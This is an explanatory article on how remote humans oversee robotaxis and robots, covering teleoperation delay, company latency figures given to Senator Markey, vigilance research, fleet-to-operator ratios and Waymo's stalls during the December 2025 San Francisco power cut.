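People can work with far longer delays if they stop steering continuously. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how someone on Earth might operate a robot arm in space. A signal takes five to six seconds to reach the moon and return through a relay satellite. Ferrell (1965) found in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one.

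This prevents the swings described above because the operator never corrects an error that may already have gone. The price is time, and Ferrell could predict it from how people did the task without delay. Roughly,

time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × delay).

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), an MIT thesis that Sheridan supervised, tested the idea on a more capable arm with six degrees of freedom. Black delayed the operator's video by 3.5 seconds by running videotape through two recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes, and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay added the most time in the parts that needed precision. A task that took 10 seconds without delay and needed six waits would take about 31 seconds with Black's delay.

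The habit of moving and then pausing is hard to suppress. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later experiment with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, participants began doing this in early trials, and the researchers had to impose a pace to prevent it.

Move and wait works with wooden blocks because they stay where they are. A car in moving traffic can't pause after every small movement, and nearby cyclists keep moving while the operator waits for the next picture. But move and wait can work for a vehicle that has already stopped. Remote assistance for robotaxis is often quite similar, with software making the movements between the operator's answers.

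### What the companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case delays. The table combines the answers in their letters with what they later told his office. All figures are one-way.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
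| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

These numbers are hard to compare because the companies did not explain exactly which steps they timed. Waymo defined latency as the time to transmit a piece of information between the vehicle and the assistant. If that leaves out compressing and displaying the video, the delay in what the assistant sees is longer than the reported latency. Motional's large difference between directions is plausible, since video contains far more data than a short reply. The scale-model car had a similar imbalance, with delays of about 300 ms from the car and 100 ms to it.

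Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, noting that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own latency figure for overseas staff is two thirds higher. Both have a point, because distance could explain about half of the extra 100 ms. Light in optical fibre needs at least 55 ms to travel from San Francisco to the Philippines, where Waymo's overseas assistants work.

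Waymo's median delays in each direction add up to 300 ms for US centres and 500 ms for those abroad. People in the experiments had clear difficulty driving with delays like these. But Waymo's assistants do not drive, and Waymo says it has avoided remote driving because driving is far more sensitive to latency. Tesla's figures are the most important ones missing, since its staff may drive remotely.

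According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous. In March 2026 the office announced that a forthcoming bill would set standards for it. A limit designed for remote driving would not suit remote assistance, because delay causes a different kind of harm in each.

A remote driver helps keep the vehicle in its lane, and delay makes the steering unstable. During remote assistance, the vehicle's own computer does the steering, so a late answer from the remote human cannot make the vehicle weave, but it can keep the vehicle waiting and be out of date when it arrives.

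How long an assistant's answer stays valid depends on how quickly the scene changes. An answer about which lane some cones have closed will probably hold for hours. One about whether a bus has its stop signals on may hold for only a few seconds, and one about whether a pedestrian is about to step out is nearly useless by the time it arrives. A sensible limit on delay would therefore depend on the question and cover the whole time from the vehicle's last picture to its action. If that time is five seconds, replacing an assistant abroad with one in the US shortens it by about 0.2 seconds.

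Markey's office asked whether high latency had contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Latency could have contributed only if the bus's signals changed during the delay. If the signals were on throughout, the remote assistant had an accurate picture and still made the mistake, so a faster link would not have prevented it.

### The time budget

A remote person can prevent harm only if everything they need to do fits into the time available. As an inequality:

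notice + transmit + understand + decide + return + act < time to harm

The time to act includes the time the vehicle needs to stop and any time it waits in a queue for an available human supervisor.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. A delay of 250 ms in each direction adds half a second to a remote driver's response time, during which the car covers about 7 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, a driver in the car who brakes after one second, decelerating at 7 m/s², stops in about 28 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time and braking needs about 35 metres, so the car is still moving at almost 30 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

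That example assumes a remote driver who is already watching the road. A remote assistant would only start watching at that moment, and the people in Lu and colleagues' experiment needed at least 7 seconds of video to place the surrounding cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 100 metres in that time. Halving the network delay would save only 3.5 metres. Understanding the scene therefore takes an assistant much longer than the network delay, so companies would gain more from clearer questions than from a faster network.

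In a sudden emergency, a vehicle with a remote assistant rather than a remote driver has to protect people by itself, because the assistant would respond too late even without latency. Waymo accepts this, and wrote to Markey that requests for assistance "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Markey's office argues that every millisecond of latency counts in such an emergency, which is true when a remote driver is controlling the vehicle.

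The software can lengthen the time to harm before it requests help. If the vehicle pulls off the road first, the remote assistant has minutes to respond. Stopping on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may not leave enough time, because a train or another vehicle can still hit it.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to drive slowly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the remote driver in the example would stop within about 8 metres. Low speed also allows gentler steering, which makes the control loop more tolerant of delay. Tesla's system also checks connection quality before it accepts an operator's commands. But a speed limit does nothing about a lorry approaching from behind, and a car moving slowly on a fast road is a hazard. Low speed doesn't prevent misjudgements either, since all three remote-driving crashes that Electrek described happened below 10 mph,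 though it probably made them less serious.

A predictive display is meant to hide the delay. Software calculates how the car will respond to the driver's latest commands and shows the result immediately instead of waiting for the video. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews such systems and cites an experiment with 57 people in which a simple predictive display improved performance by 20%. However, the display's accuracy depends on its model of the car. In the paper's own tests, a standard model that assumed constant acceleration and rate of turn was wrong by about a metre on average after one second, which could easily be enough to make the driver hit a parked car. A model of the car also cannot show a child who ran into the road after the camera took its last picture.

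Zhang and colleagues moved the prediction into the vehicle. Their software uses the last two seconds of the operator's commands and a laser scan of the surroundings to predict the path the operator intends, then steers along it. The operator still uses a wheel and pedals but no longer directly controls the steering. In simulated drives, this improved speed, accuracy and steering effort when the delay was above 200 ms. It did not help with shorter delays, because people adapted on their own. The predictions were accurate enough only up to about one second ahead, where the average error was half a metre. They also depend on commands the operator gave before seeing any new danger, so the software may continue along a path the operator would now abandon.

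Waypoint commands are less sensitive to delay. The person marks points or a path on a screen, and the vehicle drives there by itself. Robotaxi assistants do something similar when they suggest a path around an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing points is demanding, that the vehicle's speed becomes uneven if the next point comes late, and that operators often cannot see well enough to choose a path free of obstacles. Alternatively, the person can mark a broad corridor and let the vehicle find a safe path inside it. Either way, the vehicle's software must detect obstacles reliably, and the vehicle may have requested help because its software could not.

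When the link fails altogether, the vehicle has to stop without help. Five of the seven companies described some version of this in their letters to Markey. Waymo's vehicles can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's perform a "Minimum-Risk Maneuver". Interiano wrote that if nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it would do something like pull safely off the freeway.

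Designers also have to decide how long the vehicle should wait before it treats the link as lost. The video delay in Testouri and colleagues' trial sometimes exceeded 300 ms, so a cut-off that short would have stopped the car even when the link was working. But with a cut-off of one second, a car at 10 mph would travel about 4.5 metres with nobody in control.

An automatic stop is a good safeguard when the software was driving competently and had only requested advice, but it is much weaker when a person has taken over because the software could not handle the situation. Markey's office notes that the companies' plans depend on a vehicle being able to reach a safe place without guidance. If the link fails while a person is remotely driving around a crash scene, the vehicle may only be able to brake where it is, which could block an ambulance.

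## Can a person stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails?

Network delay matters only after the person monitoring a machine remotely has noticed a problem. Noticing is hard when problems are rare, and people struggled with it long before robotaxis existed.

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Radar operators worked eight-hour shifts, as Noyes notes in a history of the subject. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

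### Mackworth's clock

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had participants watch a six-inch pointer, like a clock hand, move around a plain white face. The pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it jumped twice the usual distance. Participants had to report each jump. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some people did this for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

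Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. People who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also asked some participants to wait for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the phone rang after an hour and the caller encouraged them to try harder. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's work, but a noticeable interruption did.

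Later experiments confirmed that the decline comes early. A 1974 review by Teichner found that it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

The best known meta-analysis is by See and colleagues, who in 1995 combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In the vast majority of conditions, people got worse at telling signals from other events the longer they watched. The average effect size was 0.71, which is moderate to large by psychology's usual standards, though it varied a good deal with the type of task. These results make the decline one of the more reliable findings in the field, but researchers still disagree about what exactly declines.

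### Missing more without seeing less well

A person can miss a fault because they could not tell it from normal behaviour, or because they suspected it but did not act. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose a person monitoring robotaxis judges how wrong each event looks. Some ordinary events look a little odd, and some real faults look almost ordinary, so the monitor can't always tell them apart. The monitor reports any event that looks worse than a certain threshold. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and reporting an ordinary event is a false alarm.

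Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart real faults and ordinary events look to the monitor on average, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, measures how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A higher criterion means that the monitor needs more convincing. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

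where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. Now suppose that the monitor's results change as follows during a watch.

| | Start of watch | Later in watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The monitor now misses three times as many faults, but sensitivity has fallen by only 12%. Most of the extra misses come from the higher criterion, which means the monitor is less willing to report that something is wrong. The change in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate to about 76%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered it to about 87%.

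Rare faults push people in this direction. In 1,000 events with one real fault, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one. Anyone would learn from this to doubt their suspicions. In fact, someone who wanted only to make as few errors as possible, and counted every error equally, should set the criterion at

c = ln(odds against a fault) ÷ d′.

With a sensitivity of 2.93, this person would catch fewer than half of the faults if there were one per 100 events, as on Mackworth's clock, and fewer than one in five if there were one per 1,000. At the lower rate, the criterion returns to the midpoint only if missing a fault counts as 999 times worse than a false alarm. A missed fault on a public road may well be that much worse, but false alarms are the errors a monitor hears about every day.

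People also seem to begin a watch expecting too many signals. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which found that much of the rise in the criterion came from participants lowering their expectations towards the true rate. An experienced robotaxi monitor already knows that faults are rare, so they may start the shift with a high criterion. Their performance might then hardly decline during the shift because it was already poor at the start.

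Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity falls as well. See and colleagues measured sensitivity, but their figure of 0.71 doesn't settle the dispute, because participants in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can't fall any further when people become more cautious, so the formula wrongly counts the drop in hits as a loss of sensitivity.

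Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. The stream also included lures, the names of other creatures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only the targets with these lures, people still became more cautious over time but showed no loss of sensitivity. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and think it would be wrong to conclude that no kind of watch involves a loss of sensitivity.

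Newer studies avoid the problem by varying signal strength and tracking how detection changes at each level. This also lets researchers identify lapses, when a person fails to respond to even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults this way in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and found that they became more cautious, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (2023).

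*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of this kind, in which 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, against moving visual noise. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the evidence was decisively against one. Participants did become more cautious and lapse more often.

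Not all recent results agree. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched for images that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest, and their sensitivity and willingness to respond fell over time. But the study used the older method of calculating sensitivity. On balance, people clearly become more cautious and lapse more often, and any loss of sensitivity is probably smaller than See and colleagues estimated.

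In remote monitoring, a sharper picture would therefore do little to stop the decline. An employer could also accidentally make it worse, for example by judging staff on how few vehicles they delay, which would give them a good reason to let doubtful cases pass.

### Why attention fades

One popular explanation, resource depletion theory, is that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. This fits reports from people who do such tasks that they are tiring and stressful. It also fits the finding that Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break.

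Depletion explains the effect of the telephone call much less well, because those participants improved at once without any rest. McCarley and colleagues argue that their results also count against depletion, because tired participants should have become worse at telling the marks apart.

Other psychologists think the problem is underload, meaning that so little happens that people stop thinking about the task and respond out of habit, or start thinking about something else. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 68 research reports, found that people's minds wandered more the longer a task went on. It combined nearly half a million answers from more than 10,000 people whom researchers had interrupted to ask what they were thinking about. This is strong evidence that people's minds wander, but weaker evidence that this makes them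 miss signals, since boredom could easily cause both.

A related view is that drifting is a choice, though perhaps not a conscious one. A person keeps weighing the value of watching against the value of thinking about something else, and watching becomes less appealing when nothing happens. *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), describes experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. This would be surprising if performance declined only because a mental resource had run out.

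The depletion theory is probably at least incomplete, but none of its rivals explains everything either. Lupiáñez and colleagues expect several causes to act together, and Klein and Feltmate conclude much the same. The cause matters in practice because a depleted monitor needs rest, whereas an underloaded one may need more to do.

### Is the laboratory too boring?

No real job consists of watching a pointer go round a blank dial, as people do in some experiments on alertness. In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that alertness declines in such experiments because researchers design displays that bore people and leave them feeling that they have no control. Real workplaces need not have these features.

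Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast this with the view of Joel Warm and colleagues, who held that automation makes a decline in alertness more likely, however good the display is, because it moves people from controlling a machine to supervising it. Wohleber et al. point out that military drone missions are often monotonous, and that Warm and colleagues also found a decline in a study of drone operation.

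Experiments with more complicated displays give some support to each side. Jerison (1963) asked people to watch three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. But Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, sometimes for several hours, and found little or no decline. Hancock's supporters could reasonably cite this second result. However, the National Academies note that Adams's participants missed many signals throughout, so the lack of decline doesn't mean they performed well.

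Laboratory tasks may even understate the problem in one respect. Signals in a typical experiment come every few minutes or more often, because researchers need enough of them to calculate a hit rate. A person watching a mature robotaxi service might see no serious fault for weeks. Such long gaps are hard to reproduce in an experiment, and what is known about expectation suggests they would make people more likely to assume that nothing is wrong.

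Detection also depends on the type of signal. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view until someone responds. A monitor whose mind wandered for a minute will still find a robotaxi stopped in a live lane, but a cyclist about to pass behind a van is visible only briefly. The laboratory findings therefore apply most strongly to brief dangers, which network delay already makes the hardest for a remote person to prevent.

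### Watching drones and automated cars

Drone crews were among the first to supervise machines from a distance for whole shifts. Automated systems keep the aircraft flying, and an operator may spend hours watching a house in case someone comes out. MIT News reported that crews of the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, worked shifts of up to 12 hours.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation of this sort of work. One person supervised several unmanned vehicles, which mostly planned their own work and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. People became less able to stay focused as the session went on, and were distracted for almost half of it.

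Distraction did not always hurt performance. The second-best performer was distracted for about a third of the session but kept switching back to check on the vehicles. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. This is encouraging for jobs in which a late response does little harm, but less so for a monitor who has to catch something that begins and ends between two glances.

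People who monitor a machine from inside it also lose attention, even though they feel it move and share the danger. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards that the automation could not detect. Participants found 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They rated the task as demanding and stressful, which is some evidence that monitoring is more than just dull.

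Two of the same researchers found a similar result in another study. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers of automated cars must stay alert but clearly do not, and that the problem "gets worse as time passes".

Nobody was in danger in these simulators, and real fear might keep people more alert. Incidents outside the laboratory suggest that fear is not enough. Mackworth's work began with radar operators aboard aircraft. In 2009 the two pilots of Northwest flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, where they were supposed to land. In 2018 the test driver of an Uber automated car was looking away from the road before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Being on board therefore does not by itself keep people alert. This evidence does not show whether on-board monitors lose attention more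 slowly than remote ones, because the studies did not compare the two.

Recent experiments on remote vehicle monitoring don't settle that either. In the Cranfield study of vibrating vests, for instance, the hazards arrived about ten seconds into each trial, so the study tested whether people can take in hazards they are expecting. It offers little evidence about whether they would still be watching after an uneventful hour.

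A person who has seen the automation succeed many times also checks it less often than they should. Researchers call this automation complacency. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch, complacency depends more on trust and on what else the person has to do, so it can affect someone who is busy and wide awake.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed more of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency mainly appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

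It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often. Someone monitoring nine vehicles can watch only one at a time, so it makes sense to spend less time on those that have caused no trouble. People go wrong by checking too rarely, and they have no good way to judge how often is enough, because a long run of successes looks the same whether the next failure is a day or a year away.

### Shorter watches and breaks

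Breaks have the best evidence of all the remedies. Mackworth's half-hour rest helped, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. In another experiment, reactions sped up after an interruption at 40 minutes, and more so when the interruption was longer.

These findings suggest that people should watch continuously for only about half an hour before changing to other work. That is expensive, since an operations centre would need enough people to rotate. Each new monitor also starts without knowing what has been happening, so very short watches could keep monitors alert but leave them poorly informed.

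Robotaxi and trucking companies use much longer periods. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora's remote assistance specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. They get lunch and other breaks, during which they must leave their workstations, and can take time off if they are too tired. At May Mobility, most agents work from 9:45 am to 6 pm, with half an hour for lunch and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, according to the company's letter to Markey.

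Aurora's 12 hours are only partly comparable to Mackworth's half-hour, because Aurora's specialists respond when a truck sends a request for help. They do not watch the trucks continuously, so they do not have to detect a rare signal in a stream of ordinary ones.

Fatigue is the more relevant risk for Aurora's specialists. A specialist at the end of a 12-hour night shift may answer a request promptly and still misjudge the scene. Sleep loss slows reactions and causes lapses even in tests lasting only a few minutes, as Klein and Feltmate describe. Aurora did not publish its specialists' error rates by hour of shift, which would be the most direct evidence of whether 12 hours is too long. Such a shift would be harder to defend at a company whose staff monitor the fleet, as Zoox's do.

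### Side tasks

If the problem is that monitors have too little to do, giving them another task might help, but the evidence is mixed. The second-best performer in Cummings and colleagues' study was often distracted, but Mackworth's participants missed more signals while they waited for the phone to ring.

Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had been looking away didn't affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard directly ahead. But a hazard like that attracts attention by itself, and participants only had to press a button, without working out why the car was in trouble or what to do about it. The result supports allowing side tasks when an obvious signal will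 call people back, but it is little evidence about people who have to find the signal themselves.

May Mobility and Aurora take the opposite approach. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing on its workstations, and Aurora restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation. These rules make sense while someone is handling a request. During long quiet periods, they remove the most obvious distractions but cannot prevent daydreaming, and they may make the work duller.

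### Test events and feedback

An operations centre could also make faults less rare by inserting artificial ones. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The National Academies cite many experiments in which people detected signals more accurately and quickly when signals were more frequent. People who had trained with frequent signals still did better when signals later became rare.

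Adding artificial faults can also increase false alarms. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were signals between 2% and 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose as the share increased. A lower criterion, meaning a greater readiness to report a signal, would produce this pattern. For a remote monitor, a false alarm might mean stopping a healthy vehicle in traffic, so a company would have to decide how many unnecessary stops it would accept for each fault caught. The artificial faults must also resemble real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the tests.

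Inserted faults also let the employer tell the monitor how they did, because the employer knows the right answer. Mackworth found that feedback reduced the decline, and a new experiment supports this. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute task with 900 trials. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with periodic feedback. Feedback also limited the shift towards caution. However, 18 minutes is far shorter than a working shift, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last through months of the same messages.

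Monitors get very little of this kind of feedback in real operations. A monitor who dismisses a real fault may never learn that it was real, especially if the vehicle recovers.

### Attention tracking and alerts

A system could detect when people are not alert instead of trying to keep them alert. Eye-tracking cameras can show whether someone is looking at the screen, which would catch the most obvious failures. They are much less useful for detecting someone who is looking at the right vehicle while thinking about something else.

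In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's eye movements as they watched two robots at work through six video feeds, then asked them why their gaze had moved. Some patterns were common to many participants, but others varied between people and tasks, so a single standard for normal viewing would misjudge some attentive people. Zhou and colleagues also stress that eye tracking alone cannot establish why someone's attention shifted. Brain activity sensors may eventually do better, and Lupiáñez and colleagues report progress in distinguishing mind-wandering from attention in real time. But the bodily signals that Smith and colleagues recorded in their aircraft simulator did not predict comprehension.

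Alerts can bring a distracted person's attention back to the task. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), people supervised several simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted for much of the time but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. This is a reason to alert people only when their attention has lapsed, but that requires tracking attention in a way that doesn't yet work well.

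An alert about the vehicle, by contrast, points to the problem itself. Whether people notice it depends a good deal on its design. The National Academies report that during long watches people generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and do better still when the same signal is both heard and seen. They are also less likely to miss signals that are stronger or last longer. Making a warning loud, visible and persistent is cheap, and there is good evidence that it helps.

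But such a warning can only cover faults the software has detected. If a company relies on it entirely, its staff no longer need to watch, and their alertness matters less than whether the software can detect when the vehicle needs help.

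## How many machines can one person oversee?

Most robotaxis need no help most of the time, so one remote person can look after several. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise while keeping performance acceptable. Companies care about it because a robotaxi that kept one remote employee busy all day would save little on wages.

### The fan-out formula

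In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed a simple way to estimate fan-out for robots. It uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it ready to work alone again. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

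Suppose a delivery robot can drive for 20 minutes before it needs 30 seconds of help. In those 20 minutes, one person has time to help 40 other robots, so the fan-out (the number of robots one person can oversee) is 41.

No real operator would reach that number, because the person would have to work without a pause and the robots would have to need help in perfect rotation. The calculation also ignores the time it takes to switch between robots. An operator who turns to a new robot first has to work out where it is and what it is trying to do, which *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the "context-switch cost". If that takes 15 seconds, each request occupies the operator for 45 seconds and the fan-out falls to 27.

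Robots that need help at random times also have to wait while the operator helps others. With 41 robots and the original average times, a standard queueing calculation that assumes both times are exponentially distributed gives an average wait of about 2 minutes 20 seconds before help begins. About five of the robots are out of action at any moment. That may be acceptable for robots parked on a pavement, but not for cars stopped in a traffic lane.

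When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to a model of drone supervision in 2008, the number of drones it predicted one operator could control dropped by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost situation awareness and did not realise a drone needed them.

For robotaxis, the formula's most serious flaw is that it treats each machine's problems as unrelated to the others'. Robotaxis in one city run the same software on the same streets, so one event can confuse hundreds of them at once.

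### Five vehicles or 43?

In 2025, Coventry University in England recommended about five self-driving vehicles per person. Waymo's published figures show about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each, nearly nine times Coventry's figure.

*How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* (Rogerson, 2025) describes the Coventry experiment. The set-up was much like Bogg and Birrell's simulation, again with three to nine vehicles. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring. They only had to decide whether a standby driver should step in. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately the participants decided, and how difficult they found the work.

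Participants did best with around five cars and took 13 seconds on average to respond. Their performance held steady up to seven cars and dropped considerably at nine. With only three cars, some intervened too often, perhaps because they had too little to do. These results are a good reason to avoid assigning nine cars, but a weaker reason to choose five over seven. Trained staff might manage more cars, but they would have to do so for a whole shift.

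Waymo's figure is for agents who, unlike monitors, only answer requests. The number of vehicles they can serve depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. A monitor has to divide their attention among all the vehicles all the time, so each extra vehicle leaves less for the others. Waymo would need 600 people on duty to monitor its fleet at Coventry's ratio.

The figure of 43 cars per agent counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging, so each agent has fewer than 43 on the road. But the 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by the summer of 2026, according to Entrepreneur, which would be about 57 per agent if Waymo had added no agents. The ratio of 43 results from how many staff Waymo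 chose to have, and the company has not published a test showing that it is a safe limit.

Cars that need help more often require more workers. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, once had 1.5 workers for every car, and they had to help the cars every few kilometres, according to a New York Times investigation that Guillaud (2026) cites in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*.

One person can direct even more machines by giving orders to the group. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' *HECTOR* (2026), an operator directs 80 simulated robots by adding or cancelling tasks and changing priorities, while software divides the work among them. This can get jobs done well, but an operator who is thinking about tasks is unlikely to notice when one robot behaves oddly.

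### When many vehicles ask at once

A simple calculation shows how 70 people can serve 3,000 vehicles comfortably on one day and fail on another. The request rates in it are illustrative, because the companies withhold the real ones. The number of agents busy at any moment is, on average,

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request.

If each of 3,000 vehicles requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 5 (the square root of 25), so the chance of all 70 agents being busy at once is negligible. A shared pool has this advantage because any free agent can take the next request.

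At 2.8 requests per vehicle an hour, the average workload keeps all 70 agents busy. At four requests an hour, the work would need 100 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 140 requests a minute while 200 arrive, so the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute. It grows more slowly later because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. If vehicles drive for an average of 15 minutes between requests, the backlog levels off with about 2,100 vehicles driving and 900 stopped, and each stop lasts about six and a half minutes.

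A fourfold increase across a fleet this large would take a correlated failure, in which many machines need help at the same time for the same reason. Chance alone could not produce it. Strange situations probably also take longer to assess. If each answer took a minute, two requests per machine per hour would be enough to need 100 agents.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for a reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

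Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

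During those 11 hours, Waymo's cars in the area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, appears to have counted stops as cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

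The city described a worse evening. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A stranded car blocked one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

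### How much of it was a staffing problem?

A shortage of remote staff contributed. Waymo told city supervisors in March that the surge of requests had delayed its agents' answers and its responses on the hotline. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025).

The hotline is the clearest case, since a few extra people could have handled its 31 calls in five hours, about one every ten minutes. The problem also predated the power cut. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the same hotline five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

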